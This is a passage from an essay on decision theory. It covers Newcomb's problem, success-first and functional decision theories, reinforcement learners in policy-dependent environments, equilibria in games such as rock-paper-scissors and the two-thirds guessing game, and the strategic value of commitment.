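Comparing the players' wealth seems fair only if their circumstances are alike, apart from their choices and whatever those choices make a difference to. Both sides can accept this, but they disagree about what counts as making a difference. If a choice makes a difference only to what it causes, the contents of the opaque box are part of the circumstances, and it is unfair to compare a player with a full box to one with an empty box. If a choice also makes a difference to what it is evidence of, the contents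 are among the things allowed to differ, and comparing all the players is fair.

| Players compared, with a 90 per cent reliable predictor | Average for one box | Average for both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| Those with a full opaque box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Those with an empty opaque box | $0 | $1,000 |

The argument against Casey works only for someone who uses the first row, and anyone who uses it has already rejected the causal view of what a choice affects. Some philosophers therefore think the argument ends in deadlock. Lewis, who favoured two boxes, called the dispute a standoff, and Terence Horgan, who favoured one, called it a stalemate.

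Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, comes to a similar view from the causal side. He compares the argument to noticing that first-class passengers are rich and deciding to fly first class to get rich. He thinks people face the same choice only if all the relevant facts outside their control are the same, so he uses the lower two rows. Ahmed groups people by the information they have when they choose, which favours Eva in Newcomb's problem. This is also why he separates the players in Wells's game by what they know about the light. Schwarz admits that he can't justify his own grouping without assuming what the other side denies, and he thinks Ahmed can't either.

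Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, tries to resolve the deadlock by asking what an opportunity is. He borrows a kind of example from Harry Frankfurt's work on free will. Black wants Jones to vote for a certain candidate and has put a chip in Jones's brain. If the chip detects a signal that always comes before a decision to vote for the rival, Black will make Jones vote for Black's candidate. Jones votes for Black's candidate on his own, so Black does nothing. Many philosophers say that Jones still had no opportunity to vote for the rival.

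Ahmed then changes the example in steps until it becomes a version of Newcomb's problem. Jones can press O, which pays $1,000, or M, which pays nothing by itself. A certain brain signal always comes before a decision to press M, and if the chip detects it, Black adds $1,000,000 whichever button Jones presses. Jones presses O, the signal never occurs, and he gets $1,000. Ahmed argues that if Black's plan in the voting case takes away the opportunity to vote for the rival, Black's plan here takes away the opportunity to press M without getting the million. But Black does nothing to stop Jones from pressing M, so Jones had an opportunity to press M and get the million, and he can't excuse himself by saying that he was never offered it.

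A defender of two-boxing can avoid this conclusion by denying that Black removes the opportunity in the voting case. She could also say that Jones had no opportunity to press M because the signal that always comes first was missing, but then it is hard to see how he had a real choice. The example is a problem for people who accept the usual verdict about Frankfurt's cases and also say that Casey never had a chance at the million. It isn't a problem for someone who claims only that, without the signal, pressing M would have paid nothing.

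In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow keeps a link between rationality and money but changes the measure. His two-boxer concludes that the sign of rationality is how much wealth a player creates in the long run, not how much she ends up with. This fits the causal reply, since Eva's million was in the box before she chose, but a one-boxer could again object that this is the wrong measure.

If winning means getting a higher average payoff in the same game, whether Eva wins depends on what counts as the same game. If the rules and the predictor define the game, she and Casey are playing the same one, and Eva wins easily. If the contents of the opaque box are also part of the game, they are usually playing different ones, and Casey gets $1,000 more than Eva would have in Casey's place. Schwarz notes that everyone agrees that if you could decide before the prediction which kind of player to be,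 you should decide to be the kind who takes one box.

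## Judging whole decision procedures by their results

If the kind of player who takes one box does best, one could infer that whatever such a player chooses is rational. On this view, a procedure is rational because the people who use it do best, and an act is rational because such a procedure produces it. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, calls theories built on this idea "success-first".

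### From dispositions to winning

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier used the idea to argue that it is rational to keep a promise even when you would gain more by breaking it. Suppose two farmers promise to help each other with the harvest. The help is worth 30 to each, and the one who gets help first could gain another 10 by staying at home afterwards. A farmer who breaks promises whenever he gains by it would get 40 if nobody expected it. But Gauthier thought that people cannot hide such a disposition well enough, as Parfit (2001) explains in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*. The neighbours would leave such a farmer out, and he would get nothing, while a trustworthy farmer would get 30. Trustworthiness is therefore the better disposition, and for Gauthier that makes keeping the promise rational, even though the farmer gives up 10 by doing so.

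In Greene's restatement, Gauthier's rule is that you should do an act if, at some earlier time, following a plan that includes it would have maximised your expected utility. The rule doesn't specify the earlier time, and in Newcomb's problem the right act under the rule depends on which time you pick. A plan to take one box brings in the million if you evaluate it before the prediction, but after the prediction a plan to take both boxes brings in $1,000 more than a plan to take one.

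Edward McClennen, another philosopher, proposed in 1990 using the time when the person actually made a resolution. Someone who hears about the predictor early enough resolves to take one box, and later does so. But in the usual story, the player first hears about the predictor when the boxes are already in front of her. She has no resolution to keep, so under McClennen's theory she should take both.

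In Christopher Meacham's 2010 version, you don't need to have actually made a resolution. You follow the strategy you would have chosen before you had any evidence. Greene objects that someone with no evidence doesn't know whether the prediction has already been made. With a nearly perfect predictor, a one-boxing strategy yields $999,000 more than two-boxing if the prediction is still to come, and $1,000 less if it is already past. On a causal calculation, one-boxing is therefore better only if your credence that the prediction is still to come is above 0.001. If the opaque box could hold only $10,000, that credence would have to be above 0.1. It is hard to say what credence someone with no evidence should have about the date, so the theory may not give an answer.

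The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky states the idea bluntly in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*: "Rational agents should WIN." He proposes to start with the players who leave with the most money and work out from them what is reasonable. He also thinks a rational person never envies someone just for the choice they made. He discusses an example from the causal decision theorist James Joyce, in which Rachel takes the $1,000, while Irene refuses it and gets the million. Joyce thinks Rachel can wish she were like Irene, because Irene had better options, and still believe she was right to take the money. Yudkowsky replies that Irene's only advantage is a choice Rachel could have made too.

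Chappell argues in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* that Rachel would like to have Irene's disposition while the predictor is examining her and then take both boxes anyway, so she does not envy Irene's choice.

### Decision theory as a drug trial

Greene tries to turn the slogan into a method. He follows the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1960 described a game in which you name heads or tails and win a prize if a partner in another room names the same side. The payoffs give no reason to prefer either side, so players who consider only payoffs can do no better than pick at random, and they match half the time. In practice, a large majority of people say heads. If 80 per cent do, two strangers match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the time. Schelling concluded that the best rule anyone can find for such a game is rational, whatever the reasoning behind it.

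A drug trial varies the treatment, holds everything else constant and records what happens to the patients. Greene wants to test ways of deciding like this, except that the trials are thought experiments, because a decision theory has to work in possible games as well as actual ones. His method comes down to four steps:

1. Describe what the player believes, including how likely she thinks each outcome is and what she thinks causes what.
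2. Imagine a situation in which those beliefs are accurate and she has all the thinking power she needs.
3. Choose what to vary, either the act or the whole procedure, and hold fixed whatever it can't affect.
4. Work out the average result for each version.

The claim that people who take only one box get rich assumes that the predictor is as accurate as the player believes. In Nozick's original story, the player has "enormous confidence" in the predictor, but that confidence doesn't determine the payoffs. If the predictor were secretly tossing a coin, people who took both boxes would average $501,000 and people who took one would average $500,000. Greene compares a procedure that fails because of false beliefs to a flu treatment that fails to cure someone who doesn't have flu.

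This makes the test fairer to the procedure but less useful for predicting who will win, since real players often have false beliefs. Greene also describes a version for players with limited powers. It holds the problems, the player's abilities and the time limit constant, and compares procedures, which is close to how Russell and Subramanian score programs. Only procedures can differ in this version, because an act has the same results however long the player took to choose it.

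### The act or the procedure

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 90 per cent of the time. If a trial varies the act, the contents of the opaque box stay fixed, so taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. If a trial varies the decision procedure, it has to start early enough for the procedure to affect the prediction. One-boxing then earns $900,000 on average, compared with $101,000 for taking both boxes.

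These are the same averages that evidential decision theory uses, so the standard problem can't distinguish a success-first theory from an evidential one. The transparent version, which is otherwise identical but lets you see into both boxes before you choose, can distinguish them. Evidential decision theory, like causal decision theory, recommends taking both boxes once you have seen the contents, so followers of either theory usually find $1,000 and an empty box. People who would leave the $1,000 even after seeing the million usually find the million there, and they can argue against both theories on the grounds that their followers end up poorer.

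In the transparent game, no predictor can be right about every decision procedure. Any prediction will be wrong about a player who decides to take both boxes if she sees the million and only the empty box if she doesn't. If the predictor expects her to take one box, it puts the million in, and she takes both. If it expects her to take both, it leaves the million out, and she takes only the empty box.

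The smoking lesion separates the theories in another way. Susan enjoys smoking and believes it is correlated with lung cancer only because a certain condition tends to cause both. Suppose a fifth of people have the condition, all of them get cancer, and nobody else does. If 80 per cent of people with the condition smoke and 20 per cent of the rest do, then half of all smokers get cancer, but only about 6 per cent of non-smokers do. Let smoking be worth 1 to Susan and cancer −100. A simple evidential calculation gives smoking a value of −49 and not smoking about −6, so it favours not smoking.

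Greene's trial has the opposite result. Neither Susan's act nor her procedure can affect who has the condition, so a fifth of each group gets cancer. People with a smoking procedure average −19, and those with a non-smoking procedure average −20.

| What the trial varies | What it holds fixed | Standard problem | Transparent problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Everything the act doesn't cause | Both boxes | Both boxes | Smoke |
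| The act | Only what the act gives no evidence about | One box | Both boxes | Don't smoke |
| The procedure | Everything the procedure doesn't cause | One box | One box | Smoke |

Defenders of evidential decision theory dispute the last entry in the middle row. They argue that Susan can feel the urge that the condition produces, and that once she accounts for it, her choice gives her no further evidence about her health. If they are right, smoking is the right choice under evidential decision theory too.

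Greene concludes that causal and evidential expected utility are a distraction in Newcomb's problem, and that the real disagreement is over whether to vary the act or the whole decision procedure. He varies the procedure because, although false beliefs, weak abilities and bad luck can keep people from their goals, it would be odd if their rationality did too. If people are equal in the other respects, whoever does best should be the most rational. Someone who cares only about the effects of acts can consistently reject this. Greene says that such a person should accept that rational players end up poorer here, and should stop saying that the predictor rewards irrationality, since the predictor rewards players it expects to one-box.

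The method therefore doesn't settle the dispute over wealth. It does let one-boxers recommend smoking without relying on Susan's urges, and does so more neatly than most rival accounts. But it also makes the date of the prediction very important. If the predictor made the forecast before the player was born, her procedure can't have affected it, and Greene says that a trial of such a case would test whatever produced the player, not her rationality. A one-boxing procedure then earns her nothing, even though the boxes and the predictor's accuracy may be the same as when the prediction comes later.

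### A slogan that can favour either side

In the short story *Rational Agents Win*, Omega, the superintelligent predictor from Yudkowsky's essay, sets out two boxes with fingerprint scanners that open only for Irene. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that she wouldn't open the transparent one. Omega then destroys itself, and both boxes will burn their contents in five minutes. Irene opens the opaque box, puts the million in her bag and starts to leave. Rachel asks why someone who believes that rational agents win would let $1,000 burn. Irene agrees and takes the $1,000 too.

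In the comments, the author explains that leaving the $1,000 is open to the usual complaint about two-boxing. At that moment, the winning act is to open the second box. But the scene was Omega's simulation of what Irene would do, and in the real world she opens the opaque box and finds nothing. Taking the extra money gained her $1,000 in the simulation, but the procedure that led her to take it lost her the real million. So whether "rational agents win" supports taking one box or two depends on whether we judge the procedure or the act.

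Elga's (2020) short play *Newcomb University* makes each side look foolish in turn. Professor Causey works in a building where the electrical outlets scan the brain of anyone who approaches. If an outlet predicts that you will touch it, touching it gives you a shock and leaving it alone gives you a worse one. If it predicts that you won't touch it, touching it plays a pleasant tune and leaving it alone does nothing. Touching is better whatever the outlet predicts, so Causey touches every outlet he passes and gets a shock every time, while visitors and cats walk past unharmed.

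Professor Evidentia has a different machine. Last week it predicted whether she would give her visitor, Ms Neutra, an electric shock today. It did nothing if it predicted that she would, but gave Neutra 20 shocks of the same strength if it predicted that she wouldn't. Evidentia wants Neutra to have as few shocks as possible, so she reaches for the stun gun. When Neutra tries to tell her what happened last week, Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears, because knowing would make her refrain.

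Elga thinks the two situations are alike in everything that matters, so a theorist who condemns Causey has to approve of Evidentia. He suspects that the details of at least one situation mislead our intuitions, perhaps because we keep thinking of the outlets as ordinary ones.

Greene's test of procedures seems to go further than Evidentia does. Suppose the machine forecasts what she would do after hearing Neutra's answer. Visitors get one shock in total if she would shock them anyway, and 20 if she would then refrain. The better procedure therefore shocks a woman who clearly remembers that nothing happened to her last week. This is the transparent Newcomb problem with pain in place of money, and I suspect it will persuade fewer people.

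### Which tests are fair

For any decision procedure, we can easily design a game that it loses. For example, a demon could scan each player's brain, take $1,000 from anyone who uses the procedure and give $1,000 to everyone else. Chappell imagines a demon who tortures anyone whose reasoning ability rises above a low minimum. If such games counted as tests of rationality, every procedure would fail some of them, and being bad at reasoning would sometimes count as rational.

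Greene therefore requires a test to be "theory-extensional", meaning that the rewards must not depend essentially on the theory a player holds. If a demon kills followers of causal decision theory, their deaths aren't evidence about the theory, just as poisoning every patient who took a flu drug wouldn't show that the drug is ineffective. Newcomb's problem meets the requirement because the reward depends on which choice the predictor expects. Yudkowsky makes the same distinction. A being might reward only people who list their options in English and take the last one in alphabetical order, and pay nothing to someone who picked the same option for another reason. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, Omega pays anyone who takes one box, whatever their reason.

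This answers the complaint that Newcomb's problem is rigged against a particular theory, but doesn't rule out every rigged game. Suppose a demon pays $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and nothing to anyone else. The payment depends only on what a person would choose, so the game seems to pass Greene's test, yet one-boxers can't win it. Greene leaves open whether any theory does best in every appropriate test, but suspects none does.

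A stricter condition would exclude this game. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, quotes one from Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, who call a problem fair if the player's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does, or would do, in that problem. Schwarz objects that which problems count as fair varies with the meaning of "depends", which brings back the dispute over what a choice makes a difference to. Causal decision theorists will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, and if an outcome depends on whatever is evidence for it, evidential decision theory will often come out ahead. He can see a reading on which Yudkowsky and Soares's theory does best in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to their theory.

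### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares call their theory functional decision theory. As Schwarz explains it, you ask what would happen if the theory recommended A or B in your situation, rather than what would happen if you did A or B, and you choose the option with the better result. Suppose you follow the theory and can see the million in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. If the theory recommended taking both boxes, the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the million out. So you take only the box with the million.

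The theory avoids Meacham's difficulty about dates because it doesn't ask whether the prediction has already happened. But it needs a way to work out what would be true if a mathematical function gave a different output than it does. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false mathematical statement, including both that the box would be full and that it would be empty. Schwarz reports that Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as the main open question for the theory. He suggests it would be simpler to suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is at least possible.

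He mainly objects to the advice. Suppose someone threatens to reveal your secret unless you pay. Paying costs 10 and exposure costs 50. The blackmailer threatens only people he expects to pay, and his predictions are 90 per cent accurate.

| Policy | Chance of a threat | Loss after a threat | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 90% | 10 | 9 |
| Refuse | 10% | 50 | 5 |

Refusing is the better policy, so it is the right choice under functional decision theory. But anyone actually facing a threat loses 40 more by refusing. In Schwarz's version, the blackmailer wants $1 and exposure would ruin you, and Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. If ruin costs $100,000, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer is wrong less than about once in 100,000 cases. Schwarz says the blackmailer is extremely reliable, but it is hard to imagine anyone being that reliable, which may be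 part of why the advice to refuse sounds insane.

Schwarz gives another case in which functional decision theory seems to do badly even as a policy. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, the man would probably never have been born, so it recommends having them. Suppose a happy life is worth 50 to him, a miserable one 30 and never existing 0, and his chance of existing is 0.9 if the theory recommends children and 0.1 if it doesn't. Under the theory, having children is then worth 0.9 × 30 = 27 and having none is worth 0.1 × 50 = 5. A son who follows causal decision theory has no children and gets 50. The son's choice had no effect on his father, and nobody predicted it,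 so it is harder to say that his disposition earned him anything.

One reader objected that the case would be inconsistent if every generation made the same choice, because someone at the start of the line would have had no such reason to have children. Schwarz answered that he meant the father's theory to make the son's existence likely, not certain.

Schwarz also thinks that designers could get most of the benefits by changing what an agent cares about. Suppose two identical prisoners can each confess or stay silent. If both stay silent, each serves one year, and if both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Confessing always shortens a prisoner's own sentence. But if she cares about the other prisoner's years as much as her own, what matters to her is the total. Her silence lowers the total from ten years to two if the other stays silent,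 and leaves it at ten if the other confesses. So a causal decision theorist who cares about others can stay silent too. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz says that such situations practically never come up.

### Good dispositions and bad acts

Chappell adapts a case from Parfit. Tom always carries out his threats, whatever the cost to himself, and everyone can see this. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines Tom's shoes. Joe shines them, then takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats. The pill was a good idea, because Tom can now see that threatening Joe is useless. But one day Tom has a mental lapse and threatens Joe anyway. Joe ignores him, and they both die. Chappell concludes that a disposition can be well worth having even when acting on it is foolish.

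In an earlier post, *Desirable vs. Rationality-Enhancing Dispositions* (2009), Chappell distinguished dispositions that are good overall from those that are good because of the acts they lead to. Joe's disposition is of the first kind, since its benefit came from Tom's reaction to it. Chappell first thought that dispositions of the second kind always make the acts they produce rational. He withdrew this claim in *Callous vs Caring Consequentialists* (2009), and now holds it only for dispositions that work as generally reliable rules of thumb, such as never killing anyone even when killing seems to do some good.

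Gauthier had already replied to Parfit's version, in which the two men are on a desert island and the threat is over a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational to ignore the threat and die. Later, he said that you needn't stick to a disposition once you have reason to think acquiring it made your life worse. Parfit then supposed that the disposition had saved your life earlier, so that it had still made your life better on the whole. In that case, under Gauthier's revised view, you should ignore the threat and die over the coconut, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach.

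Gauthier could narrow his claim further and say that an act is rational only if the disposition behind it is still worth having at that moment. That would save you on the island, but Parfit points out that it would ruin the argument about promises. Trustworthiness helps the farmer while he is making the agreement, but once he has received help and could secretly stay at home, he would be better off without being trustworthy.

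Parfit also asks why the benefits of accepting a theory of rationality should count in favour of its truth. Gauthier's original argument began with the self-interest theory, on which an act is rational if it is likely to be best for you. He claimed that, by this standard, it is rational to switch to his theory. Parfit credits Shelly Kagan with the objection that the two theories contradict each other, so if the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the self-interest theory is false, its support for Gauthier's theory doesn't matter. Greene's version avoids this problem by making success the standard from the start, but then we have to accept that standard without an argument from self-interest.

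In one of several replies to Chappell's post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a reader argued that acts come only from dispositions. To take both boxes, a program would need an instruction to do so in its source code, and Omega would have read it. On this view, Rachel's plan to look like Irene and then surprise the predictor is impossible, and only dispositions are worth assessing. The argument holds for a perfect predictor, but Tom's lapse was a case of imperfect prediction, and Joe faced a threat that his disposition should have prevented.

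One reply to Schwarz resembles the twist in the fingerprint story. If the blackmailer is very good at predicting you and you refuse to pay, you may be only a version of yourself that he is imagining, and your refusal keeps the real you from being threatened. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

Other readers argued that such cases are so rare that functional decision theory still does better on average. Schwarz accepts that selfish people who follow it often do better on average across a population. He prefers to judge a theory by its results across a wide range of problems, however people came to face them, and he thinks causal decision theory generally does better by that standard. He admits he can't prove his standard is better. In the blackmail table, he compares the losses of 10 and 50 after a threat, while his critics compare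 the averages of 9 and 5.

### Learners whose payoffs depend on their policy

These players all know the rules, but the programs studied in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) have to learn from their rewards. In an ordinary learning problem, the reward and the next state depend on the current state and the action. In what the paper calls a Newcomblike decision process, they can also depend directly on the probability that the program's policy gives each action. The paper's example is a self-driving car. Driving cautiously may be safer on any single day, but if people learn that these cars are always cautious, they cut in front of them, and the journeys take longer.

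The programs they study keep a running estimate of how much reward each action brings, mostly choose the action with the highest estimate, and explore less and less over time. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box with a probability equal to the program's own probability *p* of taking one box. A full box is worth 10 and the transparent box is worth 5. Taking one box is then worth 10*p*, taking both is worth 10*p* + 5, and the policy as a whole averages

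*p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*) × (10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*.

| Probability of taking one box | Reward for one box | Reward for both | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

At every stage, taking both boxes yields 5 more, so the program learns to do so more often, and its average payoff falls from as much as 10 to 5. Bell and colleagues prove that if a program of this kind keeps exploring and settles on a policy, the policy must be "ratifiable", meaning that every action it takes is the best one available given that the program follows that policy. In this game, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes. A program that stopped exploring early could keep taking one box and do better, because it would never learn what taking both yields.

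The result depends on what the predictor predicts. If it instead forecasts each individual choice with a fixed accuracy of 90 per cent, the program faces an ordinary learning problem in which one-boxing earns more on average. The same kind of learner should then end up taking one box.

A learner may never settle on a policy, as in Death in Damascus, an old problem in decision theory. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death will wait in the city where he has predicted you will be tomorrow. In Bell and colleagues' version, Death picks each city with the same probability as you do, and surviving is worth 10. Always choosing the same city gives you 0. Choosing each city half the time gives you an average of 5, which is the highest possible, and is the only ratifiable policy. But a program that always favours the action with the higher estimate, apart from a little exploration, never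 chooses evenly, so it can't settle on any policy.

A program that chooses by the logit formula can learn to mix its actions. In a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, and in simulations these programs reliably learned it if their randomness decreased slowly enough. Bell and colleagues prove that in another game, with three actions, even these programs never settle on a policy. The only ratifiable policy is to play each action a third of the time, but whenever the program gets close to this, its estimates lead it away again.

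Bell and colleagues' last example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays each move with the same probability as you do, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. If you always play rock, so does your opponent, and you draw every time. But a learner that always played rock would discover that paper wins and switch. The only ratifiable policy is to play each move a third of the time, which averages (1 + 0 − 10)/3 = −3. In the simulations, the learners kept switching moves, in longer and longer cycles. Bell and colleagues believe the learners never settle, but haven't proved it.

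The programs in these examples are simple, and Bell and colleagues expect most real environments to depend only partly on a program's policy. The learners they study also judge each action separately, as someone would who ran Greene's trial by varying the act. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners assign a value to each policy instead. Those learners settle on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider, which in this version of Newcomb's problem is always to take one box. Bell and colleagues think that learning to predict the value of whole policies could avoid the failures they found, but they say it remains to be seen how practical this is.

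## Games against other players, where rationality can cost

In Bell and colleagues' version of rock-paper-scissors, the opponent copied the player's probabilities. Most opponents have their own strategy, which the player can't see, and they may change it once they notice how she plays.

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and your opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. On average, playing paper earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 a round, rock earns 0 and scissors loses 0.25. Your best response, the strategy with the highest expected payoff against what the other players actually do, is to always play paper.

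An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the rest. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper can't be part of an equilibrium, because your opponent's best response would be to always play scissors, and yours would then be rock. In the only equilibrium, both players pick each move at random a third of the time. Someone who plays this way averages 0 against every opponent, so she can't lose in the long run, but she also can't profit from an opponent who plays rock too often.

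A strategy's exploitability is how far its payoff falls below the equilibrium payoff when the opponent plays the best response to it.

| Your strategy | Against the player who favours rock | Against a best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | +0.25 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper in a fifth of the rounds, equal thirds in the rest | +0.05 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

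Always playing paper gains an average of 0.25 a round if your opponent still favours rock, but loses 1 a round if she has switched to scissors. If those are the only possibilities, paper has a higher expected payoff than the equilibrium strategy only if you are more than 80% confident that she still favours rock.

Which strategy wins also depends on who else is playing. Suppose three players play one another in turn at rock-paper-scissors. One plays the equilibrium strategy, one favours rock and one always plays paper. The paper player finishes first with 0.25 a round, and the equilibrium player is second with 0. If a fourth player joins who always plays scissors, the scissors player finishes first with 0.75, the paper player drops to last with −0.75, and the equilibrium player still has 0.

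The guarantee of breaking even holds only for two players with exactly opposed interests. With more players, an equilibrium strategy can lose.

### Guessing what other people will guess

In a well-known guessing game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever is closest to two thirds of the average. The average can't be above 100, so the target can't be above 66.7, and picking a higher number makes no sense. If everyone sees this, the target can't be above 44.4. Repeating the argument rules out every number except 0, which is the only equilibrium.

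Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues (1999), in *One, Two, (Three), Infinity*, report what happened when three publications ran this game for their readers in 1997.

| Publication | Entries | Average | Winning number | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times (UK) | 1,476 | 18.91 | 13 | Two business-class return flights to the US |
| Expansión (Spain) | 3,696 | 25.47 | 16.99 | About $800 |
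| Spektrum der Wissenschaft (Germany) | 2,728 | 22.08 | 14.7 | About $600 |

On average, about 13 per cent of the readers chose the equilibrium, and none of them came close to winning. (The Spanish numbers started at 1, so the equilibrium there was 1.) Other popular choices were 33 and 22. Someone who expects people to choose at random expects an average of 50 and should choose 33. Someone who expects everyone else to choose 33 should choose 22. Few people seem to have stopped between the third step of this reasoning and the equilibrium.

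Some readers worked out the equilibrium but didn't choose it. Nagel and colleagues took a random sample of 50 German readers whose comments described the whole argument. 21 chose a number between 0 and 1, and 29 chose a higher one. But 19 of those 29 stayed below 10, so most of the readers who allowed for other people's mistakes didn't allow for enough of them. The average choice of all 50 was only 6.

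Some readers did better by collecting evidence. In the German contest, 21 people said they had tried the game on friends, relatives or classmates before entering. About half of them chose a number between 12 and 17, compared with 14 per cent of all entrants, and all three winning numbers were in that range. One reader ran a contest on the internet with 150 people, got a winning number of 14.81, and sent in 14.2, half a point from the number that won.

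The best guess also depends on who else is playing. Undergraduates at Bonn who had five minutes to decide never chose 0. According to ChessBase's *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest*, the target (two-thirds of the average guess) in the first round of Nagel's original experiment was 24.49, so the average guess was about 37. Among game theorists, between 20 and 40 per cent chose 0. If 40 per cent chose 0 and the rest averaged 20, the target would be 8, so 0 would still be too low.

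One irrational player can be enough to invalidate the argument for the equilibrium. In *Uncommon Belief in Rationality*, Shi and Naumov (2024) consider three players who each choose a whole number from 1 to 10, aiming for two thirds of the average of the other two players' numbers. The target can't be above 6⅔, so a rational player never chooses a number above 7. If all three are rational, believe the others are rational, believe the others believe this, and so on, the highest number any of them would choose falls from 7 to 5, 3, 2 and finally 1, which is the equilibrium.

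Now suppose the third player is a small child who might say anything. Each adult can rule out numbers above 7 for the other adult but not for the child. The highest possible target is then two thirds of 8.5, or 5⅔, so the adults' limit falls only to 6. One more step brings it to 5, where it stays, because two thirds of the average of 5 and 10 is exactly 5. A rational adult could therefore choose anything from 1 to 5, depending on what she expects the child to do. If the child is a genius who knows that the adults underestimate her, she can rule out choosing anything above 3.

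With only two players, this guesswork is unnecessary. If you say 0 and your opponent says 30, the average is 15 and the target is 10, so you are closer. The lower number always wins, so 0 can't lose. Yet *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) uses a human baseline in which only 11.9 per cent of students chose 0, as did 37.7 per cent of professionals at conferences on decision-making. If a win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5, someone who always says 0 would average 0.94 against these students and 0.81 against the professionals.

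Trencsenyi and colleagues then had two language models play, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, both now several generations old. They varied how much of a character each model had to play and whether it first had to predict the opponent's guess. With the most elaborate set-up, Haiku's average depth of reasoning was within 0.02 steps of the human average. Sonnet was further from people overall, and more elaborate set-ups tended to increase the distance. A standard economic model of learning, which picks numbers by the logit formula with λ = 2.39, averaged 11 against the human average of 29, but it never chose 0.

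The researchers were testing how well programs imitate people, so a good score doesn't mean good play. People fail to notice an answer in this game that can't lose, and a program that matches them closely must miss it too.

### The cost of being known to be rational

The other players' beliefs about you haven't mattered so far, but they do when an opponent chooses a move by working out how you will respond.

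Suppose a firm has a market to itself and earns 3. If a second firm enters, the incumbent can yield or fight a price war. Each firm earns 1 if the incumbent yields and loses 1 if it fights. The second firm earns 0 if it stays out. If it assigns probability *f* to a fight, it expects to earn (1 − *f*) − *f* = 1 − 2*f* by entering, so it stays out when *f* is above 0.5.

Once the entrant has come in, the incumbent earns 1 by yielding and loses 1 by fighting. So if everyone knows that the incumbent maximises its payoff, the entrant will come in, and the incumbent will yield and earn 1. The incumbent would earn 3 if everyone believed it was vengeful, because the entrant would stay out.

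| What the incumbent would do | Entrant expects it to yield | Entrant expects it to fight |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 1 | 3 |
| Fight | −1 | 3 |

The incumbent gains only from the entrant's belief that it would fight. An incumbent that would yield gains 2 by moving from the left column to the right. For any given belief, being willing to fight never earns the incumbent more, and it loses 2 if the entrant comes in anyway. The incumbent therefore does best if it is a maximiser but the entrant expects it to fight.

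That is hard to arrange if people can see what you are like. The case for being vengeful, like Gauthier's case for being trustworthy, assumes that dispositions are hard to fake. Suppose entrants can see the incumbent's disposition but make the wrong choice one time in ten. The vengeful incumbent then averages 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 2.6, and the maximiser averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. The vengeful incumbent does better as long as entrants are wrong less than a third of the time.

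Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that being unalterably and visibly rational isn't always an advantage in a conflict. He was particularly interested in how a rational person could get round this. In one of his examples, a house buyer makes a binding bet with a third party that he won't pay more than a certain price. The incumbent could do something similar by publicly signing a contract to pay a charity 3 if it ever yields. Yielding would then be worth 1 − 3 = −2, so even a maximiser would fight. The entrant would therefore stay out, and the incumbent would earn 3 without having to pay the charity.

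The incumbent in this case is perfectly rational at every step. It previously lacked a way to commit itself, so the lower payoff of a known maximiser is better attributed to its inability to commit than to its rationality. But someone who can't make such a contract, and whose character is plain to others, would do better with a worse temper.

If entrants can't see an incumbent's character, the advantage disappears. Suppose they know only what share of incumbents are vengeful. When the share is below half, entrants always enter, and vengeful incumbents lose 1 while maximisers earn 1. When it is above half, entrants stay out and both kinds earn 3. Vengeful incumbents never do better than maximisers, and they do worse whenever an occasional reckless entrant comes in. If the kind with the higher average payoff spreads, the vengeful share falls below half, after which everybody enters and the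 vengeful incumbents die out. The economists Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved more generally in 2007 that when nobody can observe anyone else's preferences, a population can be stable only at an equilibrium of the game defined by its real payoffs.

### Biases that pay when others notice them

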